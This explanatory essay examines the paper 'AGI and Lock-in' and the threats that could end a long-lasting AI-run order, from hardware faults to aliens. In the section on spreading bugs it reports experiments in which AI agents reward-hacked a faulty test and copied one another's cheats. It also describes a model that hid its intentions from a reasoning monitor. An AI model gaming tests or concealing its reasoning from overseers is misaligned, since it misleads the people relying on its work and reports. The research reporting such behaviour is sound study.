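# What could break a permanent lock-in: the threats weighed in "AGI and Lock-in" by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman

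## What do the authors mean by lock-in, and which threats do they consider?

*AGI and Lock-in* is a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about how long a society could hold a chosen set of values or institutions in place. States, churches and dynasties have often aimed at permanence, but so far all have changed or fallen. The authors argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work a human can, would make it technically feasible to preserve such values or institutions for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Threats would remain, from failing hardware to hostile powers, but the authors think a well-prepared institution could manage most of them.

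Parts of the paper began as an unfinished report that Riedel, a physicist, wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. In July 2021 he posted *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) on his website, which already contained the central idea that an AGI with stable goals could fix those goals permanently. According to Finnveden, who spoke to the newsletter Future Matters in February 2023, the philosopher William MacAskill wanted a finished version of the notes, some 50 pages long, to cite in *What We Owe the Future*, but Riedel had no time to finish them. Finnveden therefore took over as lead author, and Shulman, who had advised Riedel earlier, contributed many of the ideas. The paper was posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, on 29 October 2022, some ten weeks after MacAskill's book came out.

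Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that people could stabilize many features of society, in many different forms, so what happens early on may settle what happens for a very long time afterwards. They contrast this claim with several more confident views of the far future. Some people expect humanity to die out within a million years. Others expect evolution to push intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection to lead everyone to the same higher goal. Still others hold that the choices of intelligent beings will never become predictable, even a thousand years ahead.

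### AGI, lock-in and the dominant institution

"AGI and Lock-in" defines AGI as a system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden said in the interview that only tasks relevant to lock-in really matter, so the argument would still hold if humans remained better at something else. He expects the first such system to be well above human level at most things, but the argument doesn't depend on this. It requires only that AGI can provide guards, engineers and administrators who cost little, are available in any number and share one set of goals.

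Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world. Finnveden's shorthand is "predictable stability", meaning that the feature will very probably last for a very long time. The probability is what a highly informed, reasonable observer would assign, so a dictator's belief that his rule is permanent is not enough.

Other definitions are stricter. The philosopher Toby Ord, as Finnveden reads him, counts a feature as locked in only when changing it is almost impossible, and the EA Forum's reference page *Value lock-in* similarly describes values that "can no longer be altered". Finnveden avoids the stricter definition because his main route to lock-in relies on AI systems with stable desires, and for such systems he sees little point in distinguishing "cannot change" from "does not want to change". Under his definition, a change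 of heart inside the ruling institution would break a lock-in, just as a conquest would. Because the definition rests on probability, a locked-in order can still fail, but this is unlikely.

Riedel's earlier notes defined lock-in more narrowly, according to Formation Research, an organization that studies the risks of lock-in. They relied on the idea of a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If an AGI singleton has values that do not change over time, those values are locked in. The 2022 definition does not require a singleton, but when the authors discuss defence, they assume a similar arrangement, in which a dominant institution has uncontested military and economic power, has any number of stably aligned AI agents, and aims to keep its power. An AI system is "stably aligned" if it continues to pursue the institution's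 goals over time.

### The three claims

"AGI and Lock-in" first argues that, with AGI, people could preserve highly detailed specifications of values far into the future without loss. Readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have said about a new case, but they could ask a stored mind directly. That mind might be a whole-brain emulation, which is a working software copy of a human brain, or an AGI designed to give mostly unambiguous judgements. Finnveden also described a fallback that needs no emulation, in which an AGI could spend years questioning a group of people about edge cases until it could predict their views well. Digital error correction, which means keeping enough repetition in the data to find and reverse random faults, would then protect the record.

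Second, the authors claim that with enough investment people could build AI-based institutions that pursue the stored values competently and faithfully, until an outside force stops them or the values themselves call for an end. This presupposes a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to control what AI systems aim at and do, and the authors acknowledge that nobody has one. Finnveden gave several reasons why lock-in needs only an easier version of it. The usual goal is an aligned system that can compete with misaligned ones on cost and ability. In the lock-in scenario, the world has coordinated well enough that no misaligned competitors exist, so the builders can use slow and expensive methods. The systems also need only roughly human ability, which makes their work easier for people to understand and correct. He added that real developers may not take this trouble, and that the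 likely result of failure is an AI takeover. A takeover would prevent a faithful institution but would not bring back ordinary human politics.

The third claim is that an institution of this kind could keep pursuing its aims for at least millions of years, and possibly for trillions, if the leading economic and military powers jointly founded it and equipped it to repel every outside threat. Finnveden said that this "basically follows" from the other two claims, but it also depends on that condition, because loyal AI agents and well-kept records do not by themselves put anybody in charge of the world. The authors assume that dominance has already been achieved and ask whether its holder could keep it. They do not address how the powers would come to agree, or whether one of them could prevail over the rest. Critics dispute whether dominance can be assumed.

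### Why the fall of past regimes is weak evidence

An obvious objection to lock-in is that past regimes meant to last have collapsed. The Nazi leadership proclaimed a Thousand-Year Reich, for example, and it lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this record but don't consider it strong evidence against a lasting AI-based order, because they think the usual causes of collapse, four of which they discuss, would no longer operate.

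Foreign intervention ended the Reich. An institution with uncontested power over the whole world would have no foreign state of comparable strength to fear.

Many regimes have ended because their founders aged and died, and the successors cared less about the founders' vision. AI systems do not die of old age, and an institution could keep copies of them in many places so that no accident would remove the ones in charge.

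New technology can shift wealth and weapons to groups that existing institutions didn't plan for. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that an established institution could counter this threat by enforcing a ban on dangerous technology, including misaligned AI.

Rebellion depends on people such as soldiers and officials, whom rulers have always needed but could not fully trust because they had their own aims. An institution run entirely by AI systems that share its goals would not have this weakness, and those systems could also watch the human population as closely as the institution wanted.

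The reply about ageing is the strongest, since it would hold for a small AI-run state as much as for a world government. The replies on foreign intervention and rebellion depend mostly on the assumed dominance and the assumed loyalty, and the reply on technology needs a ban that works everywhere and never lapses. Together, the replies give good grounds for not projecting the lifespans of past regimes onto a very different kind of institution. But they cover only causes of failure that historians already know, so they cannot rule out failures specific to the new kind.

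### The threats that remain

Redundancy shortens the list. If an institution keeps copies of everything it needs in many separate places, a local fire, flood or coup cannot destroy it. Only something global in reach, or an intelligent and organized opponent, could remove every copy before the institution rebuilt. Independence matters here, because a single flaw that all the copies share would defeat the purpose of having many. On these terms the remaining threats are:

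- hardware faults that corrupt the stored values or the minds that interpret them;
- software errors or computer viruses that spread through many copies at once;
- value drift, an unwanted change in goals as AI systems learn and adapt;
- worldwide natural disasters, such as a supervolcano or an asteroid impact;
- the expansion of the Sun, which will end life on Earth in a few billion years;
- rebels, whether humans or disloyal AI systems;
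- rival powers, including distant colonies that break away.

The authors also name three ultimate limits that even a well-run dominant institution might not overcome. It could meet an alien civilization that is already stronger at first contact. It will eventually run out of usable resources, as the second law of thermodynamics implies. Finally, a physical event could disrupt the whole universe. One example is a "Big Rip", in which the expansion of space tears all structures apart, but the authors know of no such event that standard cosmology predicts.

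### How small the yearly risk must be

Words like "rare" and "manageable" are too vague for judging threats over a trillion years, so a numerical benchmark helps. Let r be the yearly risk that a threat ends the order, and suppose r stays constant. The chance of surviving T years is then (1 − r)^T, which is very nearly exp(−rT) for small r. A 99% chance of survival therefore requires rT to be about 0.01, and an even chance requires about 0.69.

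| Time to survive | Yearly risk for a 99% chance | Yearly risk for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 1.4 trillion |

A regime with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year would last a thousand years on average, which is very long by historical standards. For it to have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, that yearly risk would have to be 100,000 times lower.

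If a single threat has a 1 in 100 million chance each year of ending a lock-in, the lock-in has a 99% chance of surviving a million years. With ten independent threats of that size, the chance falls to about 90%. So the combined risk has to be low enough, not just each risk on its own, and one badly controlled threat can outweigh all the others.

The constant rate is a simplification that can overstate or understate the danger, because an order's chance of lasting depends on the total risk accumulated over time. At a constant risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, an order has less than a 0.01% chance of lasting a million years. If the risk starts at that level but halves every century, the order has a better than 99.8% chance of lasting indefinitely. Risk might fall in this way for an institution that learns or spreads to other planets. Other threats have no steady rate. The Sun will expand on a known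 schedule, and a single encounter with a stronger alien civilization could end the order.

No one could confirm such numbers just by waiting, either, because an observer would need about 300 million years without a failure to be 95% confident that a constant yearly risk is below 1 in 100 million. For a new kind of institution, the case has to rest on showing why a given threat could not start or could not reach every copy, which is how the authors argue.

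### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that their claims about preserving information and preventing disruption "seem solid". They are less sure that people could build AI systems that remain faithful to the institution's goals. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

That is a judgement about whether the argument is right, separate from the survival chances in the table. If someone gives the claim about faithful AI a 70% chance of being true, and thinks no order could last if it is false, they cannot put the overall chance of survival above 70%, however small the risks from asteroids and disk failures are.

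That judgement also doesn't settle how likely anyone is to create such an order. The authors acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders could not later change, and that most people might reach similar values anyway after enough thought. They also suspect that stability could arise with much less effort than their scenario involves. They study the extreme case because Finnveden says such scenarios are "unusually easy to analyze".

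Lock-in can be good or bad. Finnveden told Future Matters that it would be a "huge tragedy" if a few people fixed the world's values without proper thought. But his definition also covers an open-minded democracy that has already considered every argument it could find and is now unlikely to change its mind. He also sees value in stable protections for human rights or against seizures of power.

Because the claim is about feasibility, a threat counts against the claim only if it would defeat an institution that had prepared for it. A danger that a rich and patient government could remove does not count against the claim, even if a careless government would ignore it.

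## Could hardware faults or software errors undo a locked-in order?

Cosmic rays and small electrical faults occasionally turn a stored 0 into a 1, disks wear out, and sometimes a whole data centre burns down. A dominant institution would have to protect its founding values, and the AI minds that interpret them, for far longer than any machine has lasted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument about hardware is one of the few parts of their case that anyone can check with numbers. Software is harder to assess, because a program can run exactly as written and still pursue something its founders did not want.

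### How error correction works

The simplest form of error correction is repetition. A computer stores each bit three times and resets any copy that disagrees with the other two. This fails only if two of the three copies flip before the next check. With five copies, three would have to flip. Each extra pair of copies multiplies the chance of failure by a very small number, so that chance falls exponentially while storage grows only linearly.

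Error-correcting codes do the same job in less space by adding check bits calculated from the data instead of repeating it. The classic Hamming code adds three check bits to four data bits and can correct any single flip among the seven. Threefold repetition would need twelve bits. The saving is larger for long messages. The noisy-channel theorem implies that, if errors are sufficiently independent, an engineer can make the chance of error as small as desired while storing only a modest constant multiple of the original data. The theorem does not specify which codes achieve this, but the best modern ones come close to its limit.

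Computation needs more care than storage, because a mistake in an early step corrupts every step that depends on it. The standard remedy is to break the work into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on only the most common output. Suppose a step performed by k machines goes wrong with probability e^(−ck), where c depends on how reliable each machine is. A computation of w steps then has about w·e^(−ck) errors. Keeping that number at a small target δ requires k = (ln w + ln(1/δ))/c machines per step. The total work therefore grows from w operations to about w log w. Finnveden and colleagues take this result from John von Neumann (1952) and Nicholas Pippenger (1990). If the computation grows from 10^12 steps to 10^24, the number of machines per step no more than doubles.

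These methods work on discrete numbers, which almost all AI systems already use, but they assume that errors occur independently. An earthquake that flattens a building destroys every bit stored there, however the bits were arranged. The institution therefore relies on copies at distant sites and uses the surviving copies to replace any that are lost. The information is lost only if every site fails before the first replacement arrives.

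### A petabyte for a billion years

"AGI and Lock-in" gives no figures for how much redundancy this would take. In a comment on the paper's EA Forum post, the user trammell pointed out that any fixed amount of redundancy eventually fails, and asked how much extra data it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years with 99% probability.

Finnveden addressed this question in December 2022 with a rough calculation. He assumed that a working civilization keeps the hardware in use, services it and copies the data to new machines before the old ones fail. He excluded the case of a disk that is written once and left untouched, because error correction can't help once the whole disk has lost its magnetism. For the error rate, he used a figure for ordinary working memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, which is probably higher than the rate for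 purpose-built storage. He also assumed that the computer keeps multiple copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

A billion years is about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days. A single unprotected bit therefore has a chance of exp(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹), or 0.4%, of never flipping. Repetition changes the picture quickly:

| Copies of each bit | Flips in one day that defeat the vote | Result for the petabyte after a billion years |
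|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nearly every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | 2 | About two million wrong bits |
| 5 | 3 | 99.99% chance that every bit is correct |

Finnveden put the errors in the middle row at "a million", but his formula gives nearly two million for a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits). The difference does not affect his conclusion. He also noted that the voting hardware can itself make errors, so somewhat more than five copies might be needed.

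For larger accidents, Finnveden imagined five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy, or roughly one loss every three years. He assumed that staff would notice a loss at once and replace the copy within a day. All five sites fail on the same day with probability 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, so the chance of getting through a billion years without such a day is 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. Finnveden thought this would be a heavy burden if it applied to every bit the institution ever produced, but a light one if it applied only to a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

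Finnveden's calculations stopped at a billion years, while "AGI and Lock-in" discusses trillions. Extending his formulas to a trillion years gives his 25-fold scheme only about a 63% probability of preserving everything. Storing seven copies of each bit at each of six sites would bring the probability back to 99.96%. This requires 42 times the original storage, less than twice what his scheme uses.

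The scheme is much more sensitive to slow repair. Suppose staff inspect the sites once a month, so each site has about a 3% chance of being down by the time anyone looks. All five would then be down together in about one month in 40 million, or about 300 times in a billion years. The institution would need about nine sites to regain the original level of safety. That is still affordable, but it shows why faults should be easy to notice. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that large faults usually are, because someone witnesses the accident or the system stops working. A fault that damages a rarely used file is more dangerous than a fire because it can go unnoticed.

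Adding sites does not protect against a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw that disables them all at once. Possible causes include a defect in a chip that every site uses, a repair program that copies the same wrong file everywhere, a worldwide disaster, and deliberate hacking. Even if such a failure had a chance of only 10⁻¹² per day, or about once in 2.7 billion years, it would cut the billion-year survival chance from 99.96% to about 69%. By the survival formula, a 99% chance would require common-cause failures to occur less than once in 100 billion years, a rate too low for anyone to measure in a real data system.

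Independence between copies and fast repair therefore matter much more than the number of copies. An institution can improve both by buying different hardware from different factories, keeping some copies offline, and never updating all its sites at once. With those precautions, random hardware faults look like a solved problem for an institution that is still running and still wants to preserve its copies.

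### Changes that error correction cannot see

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data accurately and executes its programs as written. If a correctly running program learns something that shifts its goals, error correction will preserve the new goals as accurately as the old ones.

The risk of goal drift depends on how AGI systems store their goals. If the goals sit in a separate file that learning never touches, protecting the file is enough, and Finnveden told a commenter that most of the paper's discussion of drift would then be irrelevant. In humans, the only general intelligences available for comparison, values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, all of which new experience can alter. Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume that AGI might be similar. They are particularly concerned about goals that depend on other concepts. For instance,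 an AI system told to protect "persons" may learn so much about minds that its idea of a person changes, which would change what the instruction means to it.

"AGI and Lock-in" proposes remedies for drift that follow the same logic as its remedies for hardware faults. The institution can often reset AI systems to an earlier, tested state, and can run an unaltered copy of the original to judge important cases. It can remove effectively random drift by putting the same question to many systems with slightly different histories and following the majority. Systems that have learned little can supervise those that have learned a lot. As a last resort, the institution can forbid kinds of inquiry that seem likely to unsettle its values, including philosophy. The paper notes that some of these measures would be seriously unethical if applied to human minds, and perhaps to AI minds as well, but its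 question is what is feasible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, though they admit they have no argument that rules out every source.

Formation Research accepts the claim about error correction and treats it as a danger. Its proposals for preventing bad lock-ins include adding random noise to an AI system's internal settings and building in regular restarts, so that the system must give up whatever it controls. Restarts have thus been proposed both to preserve a lock-in and to end one, and their effect depends on the state they restore. A restart that returns an AI system to its founders' values makes the order more durable, and a dominant institution would choose that kind. The organization also concedes that a built-in restart would fail if the system could modify its own architecture.

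### Could a harmful bug evolve and spread?

Finnveden and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a bug would accidentally copy itself through the whole population of AI systems, which would be a common-cause failure in software. Biological diseases evolve because genetic copying makes occasional mistakes, and natural selection favours the variants that spread best. Digital error correction reduces copying mistakes to practically zero, leaving almost no variants for selection to act on. AI systems would still vary somewhat because they work in different settings and receive different inputs. The authors expect this variation to be small, resets to reduce it further, and supervisors to notice anything that replicates.

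The first half of this argument is convincing. The second half is now easier to question, because behaviour can spread between AI systems through what they read, without any copying mistake. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) at Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed, and forbade them to write code merely to pass that test.

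In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did when they could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted a single persistent cheater and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Within four rounds, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the others. Cheating spread even though the models' internal settings stayed fixed and no stored bit was wrong. Agents in the first experiment also wrote their own versions of the cheat instead of copying the code, so the behaviour varied as it spread. Such variation is one of the ingredients of evolution that error correction was supposed to remove.

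These results matter for majority voting among AI systems, which helps only if the voters have not picked up the same habit from one another. If five agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently, a majority of them cheats in about 0.3% of votes. That rises to 99.8% if all five have seen a cheat accepted and each cheats 94% of the time.

Supervision gave limited protection against cheating. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. Training can also undermine a supervisor. Vaid describes how Baker and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor that read its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid its intentions.

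Other findings support "AGI and Lock-in". Among fresh agents that took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents with no exposure, so something like a reset removed most of the effect. In the networks, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating from 30% to 12%, and no agent cheated on the second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that AI agents are not inherently prone to copying cheats, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied them more readily than its OpenAI rival.

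Vaid tested commercial models from 2026 on programming tasks with one kind of flaw. "AGI and Lock-in" assumes a mature technology whose builders could study each design for as long as they liked. The experiments therefore cannot show that drift would defeat an institution using such technology, but they do show that the institution would have to control what its AI systems learn from one another as carefully as it protects its disks.

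### A flaw that every copy shares

Isolation would not help against a weakness present in every system from the start. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this objection to the paper on the EA Forum. For example, a civilization might lock in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure and the least suffering, and fill space with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems then finds an argument for a new design that seems twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but most of the civilization's AI systems share the reasoning flaw that makes it convincing, so they check it and approve it. The civilization then rebuilds itself around something its founders never valued, without detecting the error.

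Resets do not remove this flaw, because the original version has it too. Votes do not remove it either, because the voters all make the same mistake. Wei Dai considered whether the civilization could protect itself by locking in one exact design of hedonium instead of the general principle. But that design might be poor, and a different bad argument could still mislead the civilization about how to produce more of it. To ban dangerous reasoning, the civilization would need a filter that recognizes every argument able to exploit the flaw, and Wei Dai did not see how anyone could build one.

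Finnveden broadly agreed. He wrote that if a civilization wants to keep thinking about its values, the reliability of its thinking is an open question, although it can repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AI systems review it. His best guess was that a competent and open-minded civilization would usually get things right in the end. He wrote that an institution could manage the filter by "being unreasonably conservative", though he said this seemed like a bad idea. Most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy.

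The reply preserves the claim that lock-in is feasible by narrowing it. An institution can keep its values if it stops thinking, but otherwise it has to trust that its methods of thought are sound. "AGI and Lock-in" also defines lock-in by what a highly informed observer would predict. If such an observer knew about the flaw and foresaw where it leads, the outcome would be locked in, but it would differ from the one the founders chose.

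Jess Riedel reminded Wei Dai that the paper is mainly about feasibility. Wei Dai replied that feasibility may be the wrong question, because if the only workable method sacrifices 99% of the value the universe could have held, that loss matters more than whether the method works. He conceded that this criticism might be unfair, since it already seemed clear to him that lock-in is feasible with extreme losses, but this might not be clear to other readers. He also doubted that an institution could ban philosophy and keep its engineers, because new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely.

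That doubt matters most for the longest time spans. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that an institution could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so without changing at all. If a safe ban on philosophy also requires a ban on new technology, an institution that adopts such a ban too early may never learn to leave Earth, and would still be there when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

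## Could natural disasters, cosmic change or aliens end it?

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated that nature has about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. He attributed nearly all of this risk to supervolcanoes, and put asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million. The risk is small over a few centuries, but a million years contains 10,000 centuries, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of lasting a million years, the risk per century would have to be 100 times lower, and for a trillion years, 100 million times lower.

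We can't infer such a rate from humanity's survival so far. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and at Ord's rate it had roughly a 74% chance of surviving that long. Even at three times his rate, the chance would have been about 41%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore need to show that an AI civilization would be much sturdier than ours.

### Disasters over millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that natural disasters threaten humanity mostly in ways that would not affect machines. Pandemics do not infect computers. A large asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption destroys everything nearby, but most of its worldwide harm comes from particles in the upper atmosphere that block sunlight, causing crops to fail and people to starve. An AI civilization would need electricity rather than crops, and could get it from nuclear reactors or geothermal energy. Keeping copies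 at distant sites would protect it against local destruction.

"AGI and Lock-in" adds that an advanced civilization could deflect asteroids. In September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. An asteroid ten kilometres wide, roughly the size of the one linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs, has about 240,000 times the volume. Moving it would take far more force or warning, but a civilization that tracked every large asteroid could have centuries to act. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano, and supervolcanoes make up most of Ord's estimate, so the argument about natural disasters depends mainly on energy sources that work without sunlight.

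Machines also have weaknesses that people lack. The solar storm of 1859 disrupted telegraph lines on two continents, and a storm of that size could now cause a common-cause failure by damaging power grids over a wide area at once. An institution could prepare with spare transformers and equipment that it can quickly disconnect. The institution may also need to protect more than its computers. If its purpose is to protect a human society, it fails if the people starve, so it would need food stores and shelters as well as reactors. These precautions look affordable for a government with the whole world's resources, so reducing Ord's rate a hundredfold seems plausible, although nobody has measured the natural risk to such a civilization, since none exists yet.

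### The ageing Sun

The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and "AGI and Lock-in" expects this to end complex life on Earth in 1 to 2 billion years. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses a figure of about 1.1 billion. Machines might endure the heat longer than animals could, but in 7 to 8 billion years the Sun will swell and consume the planet. To last beyond that time, the institution must first move to other stars.

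An institution that wants to halt technological progress for the sake of stability must therefore wait until it can travel between stars, which it has about a billion years to achieve.

A locked-in institution might not have to move to a new star often. According to Hanson and colleagues, 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about two thousand times as long, or up to 20 trillion years. One successful move to such a star could provide light for longer than the trillion years that "AGI and Lock-in" discusses. But until that move, continued research exposes the institution's AI systems to value drift. Moving also creates distant settlements that may break away.

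### Running out of usable energy

New stars postpone the end of usable energy but cannot prevent it. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never decreases. Machines do work by letting energy flow from hot places to cold ones, such as from a star to the space around it, and this flow gradually evens out their temperatures. When everything within reach has the same temperature, energy still exists but can no longer do work.

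This limit is very far away. Ord says on the book-recommendation site Five Books that the stars will have burnt out in 100 trillion years, their remains will last for about a trillion trillion trillion years, and the last black holes will evaporate after about 10^100 years. A trillion years is 1% of the time until the stars burn out. Starlight is also a small part of the available energy. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling towards a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass.

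Even an institution that only guarded its records would need some of this energy. Correcting a wrong bit erases information, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasure that is proportional to temperature, so computing can take less energy as the universe cools. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In 500 billion years it will be about a trillion times colder, and the same energy could allow up to a trillion times as many erasures. Ord warns that hardware may not work reliably at such temperatures. He also notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel, a co-author of "AGI and Lock-in", have questioned the benefit of waiting for the universe to cool.

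After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature stops falling. From then on, each erasure uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of corrections. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that a civilization could avoid such limits by computing ever more slowly. Ord replies that this would need structures that grow without bound, which is impossible if the expansion of space keeps accelerating. The second law therefore prevents a lock-in from lasting forever, but not from lasting a trillion years.

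### Events that would disrupt the whole universe

A Big Rip could come much sooner. Whether it happens depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Dark energy is the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of space. In the standard model of cosmology, w is always exactly −1. Galaxies then move apart at an accelerating rate, but gravity and other forces hold each galaxy, planet and atom together. If w stays below −1, the expansion eventually overcomes those forces, tearing apart clusters of galaxies first and atoms last, and all distances become infinite within a finite time.

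"AGI and Lock-in" correctly says that standard cosmology predicts no Big Rip, but the standard model rules one out by assuming that w is −1. Ord reported in 2021 that measurements put w within about 10% of that value. If w is constant and below −1, a common approximation for the time remaining is 2/(3|1 + w|H√Ω), where H is the present expansion rate and Ω is dark energy's share of the universe's total energy. Ord's values for H and Ω give about 115 billion years if w is −1.1, and about 1.15 trillion years if it is −1.01. Measuring w to within 10% therefore makes a Big Rip very unlikely in the next few billion years, but cannot exclude one in the next trillion.

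Newer results challenge the assumption that dark energy is constant, but they don't suggest a Big Rip. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy changes over time. Combined with other observations, its data favoured changing dark energy over a constant form by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova measurements the team included. Physicists usually require five before they claim a discovery. In the best-fitting models, dark energy is now weakening and w is above −1. If that continued, the universe's expansion would accelerate less. But these models describe the past several billion years, and extending them over a trillion would be guesswork.

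Vacuum collapse could also end a lock-in. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a small region could drop to a lower one. The change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path without warning. "AGI and Lock-in" considers in a footnote whether someone could cause this by accident. A dominant institution could forbid dangerous experiments in its own territory but not elsewhere. Hanson and colleagues mention that an alien civilization might trigger a collapse soon after it arises.

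A collapse could also happen without anyone causing it. *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* gives a speculative argument that it probably will. In a universe that expanded forever, random fluctuations of empty space would eventually produce vast numbers of brief observers with disordered experiences. Our own experiences are orderly, which would be surprising if most observers were like that. The paper concludes that the universe must decay before such observers become too numerous, more likely than not within 19 billion years. If the risk were constant, a million-year order would have only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of meeting the collapse, but a trillion-year order would almost certainly meet it. The argument depends on disputed rules for counting observers, and no measurement supports it directly. It is a reason to doubt very long forecasts but has little bearing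 on shorter ones.

Cosmology gives no strong reason to expect a universe-wide disaster within a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are cautious about predicting anything a trillion years ahead, and reasonably so, since that is more than 70 times the present age of the universe.

### Why aliens are a different kind of threat

An institution that dominates Earth could still be weaker than an alien civilization, which may have started a billion years earlier and taken over many galaxies before the two meet. Redundancy would not protect the institution if the aliens could reach every copy, and its ban on dangerous technology would not bind them.

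The outcome would depend on the offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to attack a territory compared with holding it. If a defender can hold a star system with a small fraction of the resources needed to capture one, the order could survive beside a much larger neighbour. If attack is easier, the side with more resources or better technology could probably destroy the other. An early start may matter less after billions of years, because both sides could have reached the physical limits on weapons and engines, but the size of each territory would still matter.

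The possibility of meeting an expanding alien civilization is another argument against staying around one star. Hanson and colleagues estimate that a typical expanding civilization will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. An order confined to one long-lived star would have almost no resources to resist such a neighbour, unless defence were overwhelmingly easier than attack.

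### When might they arrive?

The estimate of when we might meet aliens comes from a model of what Hanson and colleagues call "grabby" aliens. These are civilizations that expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop only when they meet one another. The model does not specify whether they then fight or keep peaceful borders.

It begins with the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. Suppose evolution has to complete n "hard steps" to produce a civilization, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing them all within time T is then proportional to T^n. With six such steps, a planet that remains habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Since most stars outlast the Sun, most civilizations should arise around long-lived stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate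 that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Grabby aliens would explain why our civilization appeared so early. If they will soon fill the universe and leave no room for new civilizations, one like ours could only have appeared early.

The model has three adjustable quantities, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from a simple observation. They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, because hard steps completed in time should be spaced fairly evenly on average. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into it, which suggests about 12 steps, but the roughly 1.1 billion years remaining suggest about four. They take six as a cautious middle value. They estimate how often grabby civilizations arise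 by treating humanity's date as typical of the dates on which such civilizations begin. They infer how fast these civilizations expand from the fact that we see none. Slow expanders would be visible as large altered regions, but expanders moving at more than about three-quarters of the speed of light would usually arrive soon after their light did, so most observers who could have seen them would already have been displaced.

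On these assumptions, grabby aliens already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) summarizes this as roughly a billion years. "AGI and Lock-in" says the first sighting is probably billions of years away, somewhat later than the model's creators expect. The difference hardly matters for an order meant to last a million years, but for one meant to last billions, it could mean meeting aliens before the Sun forces anyone to leave Earth.

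Tristan Cook extended the model in 2022 and found that its conclusion depends on how people should reason from their own existence. If they should favour theories in which more observers like themselves exist, humanity's descendants would almost certainly encounter many grabby civilizations. If they should instead regard themselves as a random sample of the observers who actually exist, Cook estimated a chance of about 85% that no grabby civilizations are within reach. In that case, short-lived habitable planets and few hard steps explain our early arrival without a deadline.

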